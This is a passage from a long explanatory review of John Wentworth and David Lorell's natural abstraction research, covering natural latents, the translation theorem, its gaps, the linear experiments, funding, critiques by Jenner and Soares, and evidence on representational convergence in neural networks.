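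For the gas, Bob might ignore temperature and memorize the position and velocity of every molecule in one chunk. Alice's latent, the temperature, is still a function of what he knows. If her latent also included an unrelated die roll, Bob's latent would not determine it. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use the same test to check whether a concept will carry over to a future theory, much as Newtonian gravity survives as a limiting case of general relativity.

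This result is substantial because it covers every model Bob might have that meets the assumptions, but it leaves open whether real minds use natural latents. Bob's latent determines Alice's, but the theorem doesn't require Bob to have a separate concept of temperature. The paper gives informal reasons to expect one. A mind that has to pass its predictions through a narrow channel should favor the smallest mediator, and a mind that can't rely on any single observation should favor redundant variables. A theorem about learning based on these reasons would come much closer to proving convergence.

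### When natural latents exist

An exact natural latent exists if and only if X₁ and X₂ are independent given some quantity that each variable alone determines. In a table of the joint probabilities of X₁ and X₂, with the rows and columns suitably ordered, the nonzero entries then form separate blocks along the diagonal, and X₁ and X₂ are independent inside each block. The natural latent is the label of the block that contains the values of X₁ and X₂.

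A little noise destroys this structure. Two copies of a fair bit that agree 99% of the time share about 0.92 bits of information, but all four combinations are possible, so the table has only one block and there is no exact natural latent. The first copy is still a good approximate natural latent. It mediates exactly, and someone who sees only the second copy has 0.08 bits of uncertainty about it. Most interesting cases have only approximate natural latents.

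Sometimes there isn't even a good approximation. Two flips of a coin with unknown bias are independent given the bias, but one flip provides very little information about it. More data helps only up to a point. In Carol's example, the first 1,000 flips provide about 4.4 bits of information about the bias, and the second 1,000 add another half a bit. With larger batches of equal size, that half a bit becomes a smaller share of the total but doesn't disappear.

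With many observables, requiring each one alone to reveal the latent is often too strict. A single atom doesn't show whether it belongs to a dog. The 2023 version therefore requires only that the latent stay about as easy to infer when any one observable is missing. The error bounds get worse as the number of observables grows, and Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping the observables into a few large chunks.

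### Two versions of redundancy

The 2023 version is weaker in another way. It requires only that, once someone has seen either X₁ or X₂, seeing the other adds nothing about the latent, which can remain uncertain. A reader gave the example of a mirror that fogs up and skin that gets goose pimples, both depending on the temperature. If they change at about the same temperature, seeing one makes the other uninformative, but neither reveals the exact temperature. Wentworth and Lorell call such a latent "stochastic", and call a latent "deterministic" if each observable nearly determines it, as in the 2025 paper. In this example, the deterministic latent would be whether the temperature is above or below the point of change.

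*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* (June 2024) proposed building a nearly optimal stochastic latent by redrawing each variable once, given all the others. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (July 2024) showed that deterministic latents are approximately unique. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (August 2025) announced a proof that a good deterministic latent exists whenever a good stochastic one does, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found an invalid step in a lemma about resampling, and nobody could repair it. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* recovered a version of the lemma by measuring error differently.

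In August 2026, Lorell obtained a new proof with the help of AI models, which wrote it in the proof-checking language Lean. It shows that for any two finite observables, there is a deterministic latent whose total error is at most 1,771 times that of the best stochastic one. Further work soon lowered the factor to 96, and numerical experiments suggest that the true factor is around 2. With a factor of 1,771, a stochastic error of a thousandth of a bit guarantees only a deterministic error below 1.8 bits, which is useless for a concept that holds one bit. With a factor of 96, the guarantee is about a tenth of a bit. The translation theorem doesn't depend on this result, because the 2025 paper assumes a deterministic latent.

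### If the two minds disagree slightly

The translation theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make identical predictions about the two observables, but real minds don't. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows that nearly identical predictions do not guarantee nearly identical natural latents.

For example, let X₁ and X₂ be random strings of 1,000 bits. Alice is almost certain that the second string copies the first, and Bob is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. Their distributions are therefore at most 50 bits apart by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of distance between distributions. But Alice's natural latent is the whole string, with 1,000 bits, and Bob's is empty. Lengthening the strings widens this gap without limit, while the divergence stays at most 50 bits.

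This rules out a general guarantee, but the example is less worrying than "tiny" suggests. A probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ is about one in a quadrillion. Alice and Bob expect completely different things to happen, so observing both strings once would settle their disagreement. The danger is greater when neither of two minds has observed a situation, because they can hold such different expectations about it for a long time without noticing.

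### The gaps identified in 2023

Jenner and colleagues listed several problems with the theory as it stood before natural latents. One was that the theorems concerned infinite limits, although most useful abstractions work over limited distances. For example, a gear's speed matters to someone standing next to it but not to someone in another galaxy. The theorems in the 2025 paper solve this problem for a given pair of observables, since they apply to finite systems and have explicit error bounds. They don't address the related question of whether the world has distinct levels of abstraction or a smooth transition from one scale to the next.

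The results still depend on the choice of variables. Jenner and colleagues imagine two particles on a line that are always on the same side of zero. Each particle's position reveals the side, so the side is redundant information. But the same system can be described by the particles' center of mass and the distance between them. The distance doesn't reveal the side, so in these variables the side is no longer redundant. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide up the observables. They need to agree on only one division, which seems easy when the observables come from two chunks of gas. It may be much harder for an AI whose inputs are nothing like human sensory input.

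The paper also doesn't cover how a mind encodes its information. A one-way permutation scrambles data and is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The scrambled version contains all the information in the original, so mutual information can't distinguish them. Bob could therefore use a scrambled copy of X₁ as his latent. It would mediate perfectly, and the theorem would correctly imply that Alice's latent is a function of his, but nobody could compute that function in practice. Wentworth and Lorell claim only that translation is possible in principle. This gap is probably the most serious one for anyone trying to find human concepts inside an AI, because they need a translation they can compute.

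Discreteness, the idea that there are gaps between concepts, also remains unproved. For a fixed pair of observables, the natural latent is unique up to relabeling, which is some progress. But the theory treats everything the observables share as a single latent. Two patches of a spinning gear share its speed and temperature, so the natural latent contains both. One could record it as the speed and the temperature, or as two different mixtures of them, and the theorems give no reason to prefer the separate quantities that people use.

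Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation* (2025) presents a theory of concepts with similar aims, but it allows many latents, each attached to a particular set of observables. For thermometers around a house, one latent might represent the weather, which affects every reading, and another the kitchen heater, which affects only the readings in the kitchen. Eisenstat scores a model by how little unnecessary information its latents contain for any given group of observables. If two models both get perfect scores, each concept in one, together with the broader concepts above it, is a function of the corresponding concepts in the other. The agreement between two exact natural latents is a special case. The theory gives a principled way to separate the weather from the kitchen heater, because they affect different sets of thermometers. It doesn't separate the gear's speed from its temperature if every patch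 reveals both, and it still requires the two minds to start from the same observables.

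## Tests, funding and claimed progress

The theorems describe what natural abstractions would look like, but only observation can show whether the world contains them and whether people and AI systems use them. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth planned a different kind of experiment for each of the hypothesis's three parts.

### The 2021 plan

To test abstractability, a researcher simulates a realistic system in low-level detail, works out what information one region contains about distant regions, and checks whether a few numbers can hold that information. To test human-compatibility, the researcher looks at what those numbers represent. In a simulated gearbox, the researcher would hope to find each gear's rotation angle. To test convergence, the researcher trains several kinds of learning system on a simulated world with known abstractions, then looks for those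 abstractions inside the trained systems.

Wentworth hoped the training experiments would suggest theorems about which systems learn which abstractions, and that the theorems would suggest further experiments. The end product would be an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that finds the abstractions in any of a broad class of environments and outputs them in a standard format. The final test would be to apply it to the real world and check whether it returned things like trees and cars.

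One reviewer complained that the plan didn't say what would count as failure. This is a gap, because if the thermometer returned unrecognizable concepts, either the hypothesis or the thermometer might be wrong. Another reader worried that human concepts could slip in, since Wentworth would be designing both the simulated world and the instrument. Wentworth answered that information at a distance is a property of the world, like the conservation of energy, which aliens with a very different physics would also have to respect. This defends the instrument better than it defends the simulation, because somebody still has to choose what to simulate and in which variables.

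The immediate obstacle was computing time, because an exact calculation has to average over every combination of values of the noisy variables between two regions. The answer can also be too large to write down. If part of a chair has 100 patches of wood and each patch has ten possible states, a full table of their joint probabilities has 10¹⁰⁰ entries.

### The linear experiment

Wentworth therefore started with a case that standard matrix methods can handle. In *Computing Natural Abstractions* (April 2021), he built a random network of 50,000 variables, each a weighted sum of a few others plus random noise. He connected them in a flat mesh of triangles, so that most pairs were far apart, as they are in physical space. The network is like a solid object whose small pieces push on their neighbors while heat jostles them.

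He then picked distant neighborhoods of a little over 100 variables each and computed a table of covariances between them, which measure how strongly each variable in one varies with each variable in the other. Singular value decomposition breaks this table into separate channels, each linking one weighted sum of the first neighborhood's variables to one weighted sum of the second's. The number of channels with nonzero strength is the number of summary variables needed.

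| Channel | Strength between neighborhoods 1 and 2 | Strength between neighborhoods 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 0.0002 | 0.08 |
| Third | 0.0000003 | 0.0003 |
| Fourth | 0.000000002 | 0.000000003 |

Channel strengths are relative to the strongest channel in each pair. Wentworth trusted his software down to about one part in a hundred million, which leaves three channels in both cases. With a more generous view of rounding error, he put the upper limits at seven and eight. The method can't distinguish an absent channel from an extremely faint one, so the results are evidence for a good approximate summary but not for an exact one.

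The two summaries of neighborhood 1 also largely agreed, although one was for predicting neighborhood 2 and the other for predicting neighborhood 3. The two strongest variables in one closely matched those in the other, with correlations of about 0.996. The hypothesis implies this agreement, since a natural abstraction should not depend much on which distant thing one wants to predict.

Wentworth enlarged the neighborhood to test whether the method had merely found the variables on the neighborhood's edge, through which all influence has to pass. The number of edge variables grew, but the size of the summary stayed flat. He also tried networks with random long-range connections, where any two variables are only a few steps apart. In these networks, the summaries needed 10 or 12 variables and matched each other only some of the time.

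The experiment is good evidence that a system with local connections and noise can have summaries much smaller than its boundaries. But according to the theory, local connections and noise are already what produce abstractions. The network contained nothing that people have a word for and no system that learned, so the experiment couldn't test human-compatibility or convergence. One reader also pointed out that the real world is full of things like animals, which adjust many variables together to keep a few of them steady. Random weights would rarely produce such coordination.

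### Why the experiments stopped

Wentworth had hoped to extend the method to chaotic systems by treating each small region as approximately linear. By September 2021 he had concluded that this couldn't work, because chaos is not visible in a small region.

A simple example is the rule "double the number and drop the whole part", which sends both 0.3 and 0.8 to 0.6. Someone who knows only the result can't tell which number it came from, so the rule destroys information. But near 0.3 the rule only doubles the number, which halving undoes, and near 0.8 it doubles the number and subtracts 1, which can also be undone. The loss appears only when one compares the two regions.

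He went back to theory, which he described as "glacially slow". A reader objected that many useful systems aren't chaotic and that he could have tried cases of intermediate difficulty, such as linear systems with feedback. The objection seems right. The failure ruled out one route to a general tool, but he could still have run more experiments on simpler systems, including the convergence experiment, which needs only a simulated world whose abstractions are already known.

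When another reader asked about his plans for experiments, Wentworth said writing the code would take much less time than the theory. In 2023 he mentioned further experiments from the previous summer. These were relatively simple checks of information at a distance in neural networks trained on images of handwritten digits, and he did not present them as a major test of the hypothesis.

### Funding

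Wentworth did the early work on small grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports projects intended to improve humanity's long-term prospects. The fund lists a $30,000 grant for him to build a theory of abstraction for embedded agents, paid out on 22 November 2019 (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019). The first post of *Abstraction 2020*, which acknowledges the fund's support, appeared two weeks later.

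Wentworth received another $35,000 for the testing project, with a payout date of 2 April 2021. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* grant report (2021), four of its six managers gave the application the highest possible score, one gave a lower score and one did not score it. Evan Hubinger, the AI safety researcher who wrote up the grant, called *Alignment By Default* his favorite of Wentworth's posts, but he did not expect the project to change his mind much about whether alignment would happen by default. He would have supported the grant even if he had not found the project exciting, because he thought researchers with a good record should have something like tenure.

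The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $258,000 for research led by Wentworth and $230,000 for research led by Lorell, with Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as the funder. The two sums total about seven and a half times the two earlier grants combined. The same round recommended $593,000 for the research program of Sam Eisenstat, who developed the theory of condensation. The Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund both supported Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper on natural latents.

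The *Shallow Review* of AI safety research estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time people work on natural abstractions.

### Claims of progress

In September 2021, Wentworth was still optimistic, although the linear approach was no longer viable. He had proved the Telephone Theorem and generalized the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, and he felt "very close to the first big milestone", a program that takes a low-level simulation and returns its natural abstractions. The Telephone Theorem encouraged him because it replaces an intractable average over noise with a hard but far more practical search for quantities that two parts of a system share.

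Wentworth's claims then became stronger. He wrote that abstractability was "now basically proven" if his proofs held up, but noted that he had not yet addressed the dimension of the summaries. In his plan update for 2022, he described the core theory as "80% nailed down" but said the move from theory to practice was going somewhat more slowly than he had expected.

The first of these claims was wrong by Wentworth's own definition, since abstractability is the claim that the summaries have few dimensions. When Jenner and colleagues pointed this out in March 2023, Wentworth agreed that he had been overexcited. He had assumed, from experience with physics, that information which survives over long distances would fit into a few numbers, but he now thought this was arguably false in general. He also admitted that finite systems were harder than he had expected when he wrote most of the posts.

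Natural latents, introduced at the end of that year, resolved much of the difficulty with finite systems. In his update for 2024, Wentworth said they had basically solved the problem of approximation, previously the biggest weakness in his mathematics. The next step was applying the theory, which he thought would ultimately mean building a product and learning from its users.

A year later, in the 2025 edition of his yearly update, *The Plan*, Wentworth reported that he and Lorell were still publishing on natural latents, but that their main focus had shifted again, to finding the "next foothold", which he called wide open and very exploratory. He described two approaches to the remaining work. The first is to start from physical systems, such as the gas, and work out what makes particular abstractions suit them. The second is to start from trained neural networks and work out how patterns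 in the world become patterns in the network. A general answer would let researchers discover natural abstractions by looking inside networks, even without knowing beforehand what they were looking for.

Many problems remain open. Natural latents specify which information a mind has to pass around, but not how to represent it. They may identify temperature and pressure as the right variables for a gas, but they don't supply the law that relates the two. They also don't explain how to reconstruct a realistic low-level state from its high-level description. Wentworth considers the approach through neural networks even less developed. These gaps are hard to reconcile with the claim that the core theory was 80% complete in 2022, especially since Jenner and colleagues had already named representation as a missing part of that core.

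Readers of the 2025 update disagreed about how promising its new questions are. Wentworth asks why nearly every technical diagram, from circuits to dependency graphs, is made of boxes joined by lines. One reader suggested that people can't keep track of many interacting causes at once. Nobody draws a diagram explaining why methanol freezes at −98 °C and not −96 °C, because it would need an enormous number of arrows. If the reader is right, the use of boxes and lines reflects human limitations as much as the world, and a more capable mind might not prefer them.

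Another reader thought Wentworth was making too little progress for someone who believed he was close. The reader compared his method to that of Aristotle's followers, whom Francis Bacon criticized for jumping from a few examples to the most general principles. The theory of natural latents puts a particular tree and the category "tree" under one definition, although linguists treat the difference between an object and a kind as basic. The reader recommended first studying many individual words in detail, which would at least test the theory on concepts that fit it less easily than the temperature of a gas.

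### The criticism of 2023

Jenner and colleagues made three complaints about Wentworth's methods. They found it worrying that nobody had run a major experiment almost two years after the project began, given that in April, September and December 2021 he had seemed optimistic about running some soon. They also thought he stated his results too loosely for others to find mistakes in them, and made little use of related research, such as the information bottleneck, a method for finding the smallest summary of one variable that still predicts another.

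Jenner and colleagues accepted that a researcher can leave the mathematical details to others, provided someone does that work. The Telephone Theorem had been public for about a year and a half before they gave it a full formal proof.

Wentworth replied that he wanted to find the right answers quickly and wasn't yet trying to make them easy to defend. He argued that academic incentives encourage people to add formal detail before they know which formal setting is correct. He said he already had plenty of informal evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, and that for the points he was still unsure of, it was hard to know what an experiment would be measuring.

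This argument has some merit, since a precise proof about infinite systems would have been of limited use once he moved to finite ones. It is a weaker defense of the claims themselves, because a researcher can work informally and still say plainly which statements the theorems support. The phrase "basically proven" obscured this. Jenner agreed that many academics worry too much about defensibility, but thought more precision would have helped Wentworth reach true results sooner.

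Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, published his own review that month. He had once pursued a similar idea and had questioned Wentworth at length on a trip together that delays stretched to about 36 hours. He liked Wentworth's intuitions but thought Wentworth oversold his technical results.

One of Soares's examples was Wentworth's argument that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents, because a market can turn down a guaranteed gain. Suppose someone offers a deal in which Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3, and then a second deal with the roles reversed. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second, although both deals together would leave each of them $2 richer. Soares pointed out that sensible traders would avoid this. For instance, Bob could pay Alice $2 to accept the first deal. Wentworth changed his mind when he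 saw the example.

Soares objected that the theorem on redundant information, which needs infinitely many variables, couldn't explain the concept of a window, because there are only finitely many windows. The later theorems on natural latents largely resolve this objection.

His objection to the generalized Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem was more basic. The theorem assumes that the data have a short summary, but a theory of abstraction is supposed to explain why short summaries exist. Wentworth had thought that having few unknown parameters was enough to guarantee a short summary. The Cauchy distribution, a bell-like curve with very heavy tails, is a counterexample. Even when its center is the only unknown parameter, no short summary of a large sample keeps all the sample's information about the center. Wentworth conceded that this was a big gap and that he had paid too little attention to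 it.

Soares was still enthusiastic about the research, because he thought good intuitions are harder to acquire than caution about one's own results. But he expected that any definition loose enough to include windows would allow very many natural abstractions, and that a mind's design, training and goals would largely determine which ones it used. If he is right, the hypothesis could hold in a weak form and help much less with human values than Wentworth hopes.

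In a later retrospective, Jenner stood by the criticisms but regretted not saying more clearly that Wentworth's writing was far more optimistic than Jenner's own view. He also thought people were discussing natural abstractions much less than in 2023. Wentworth was writing less about them and no longer mentoring in MATS, a training program for new AI safety researchers, and other topics had drawn attention. Jenner also said some people might have quietly become more pessimistic about the agenda.

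### Evidence from other researchers

Other scientists, working without Wentworth's theory, have compared what different minds learn. The best-known recent work on neural networks is *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), in which Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung and colleagues proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. To compare two networks, they took each item in a collection, listed the ten others that each network treats as most similar to it, and counted how many appeared on both lists. Among 78 vision models, the more capable ones agreed more with one another. When language models read captions and vision models saw the matching pictures, the language models that predicted text better also agreed more with the vision models.

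The highest scores between language and vision were only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, or fewer than two shared items out of ten. That is well above chance in a collection of about a thousand items, but the networks could still differ in many of their concepts. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is mostly noise or a real difference. The measure also compares which items each network represents as similar. Two networks could represent the same pictures as alike without either having a separate internal variable for "tree", which someone trying to retarget an AI would need.

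Earlier results were mixed, as Jenner and colleagues describe. Image networks often develop similar internal features, but a 2014 study of convergent learning also found features that appeared in one network and not in another. Different training runs of the language model BERT generalized differently to new tasks. In 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained small networks on a problem from group theory and found that the networks learned different representations in different orders, even with the same architecture and sequence of data.

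These differences count against the idea that similar training guarantees identical concepts, but they don't refute Wentworth's version, which allows each mind to learn only some of the available abstractions. Agreement between networks is weak evidence for his version, because Stakenborg's explanation, that the networks learned from human data, fits equally well.

Evidence from minds with other sources of data is therefore more informative. Researchers have found human chess concepts inside AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself and so couldn't have copied them from human games. But people invented the rules of chess, and a chessboard is much simpler than a forest. Fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have nerve cells that respond to edges at a particular angle. However, these cells form a pinwheel pattern in the visual cortex of only some animals, and detecting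 an edge is much simpler than having a concept like "tree" or "justice".
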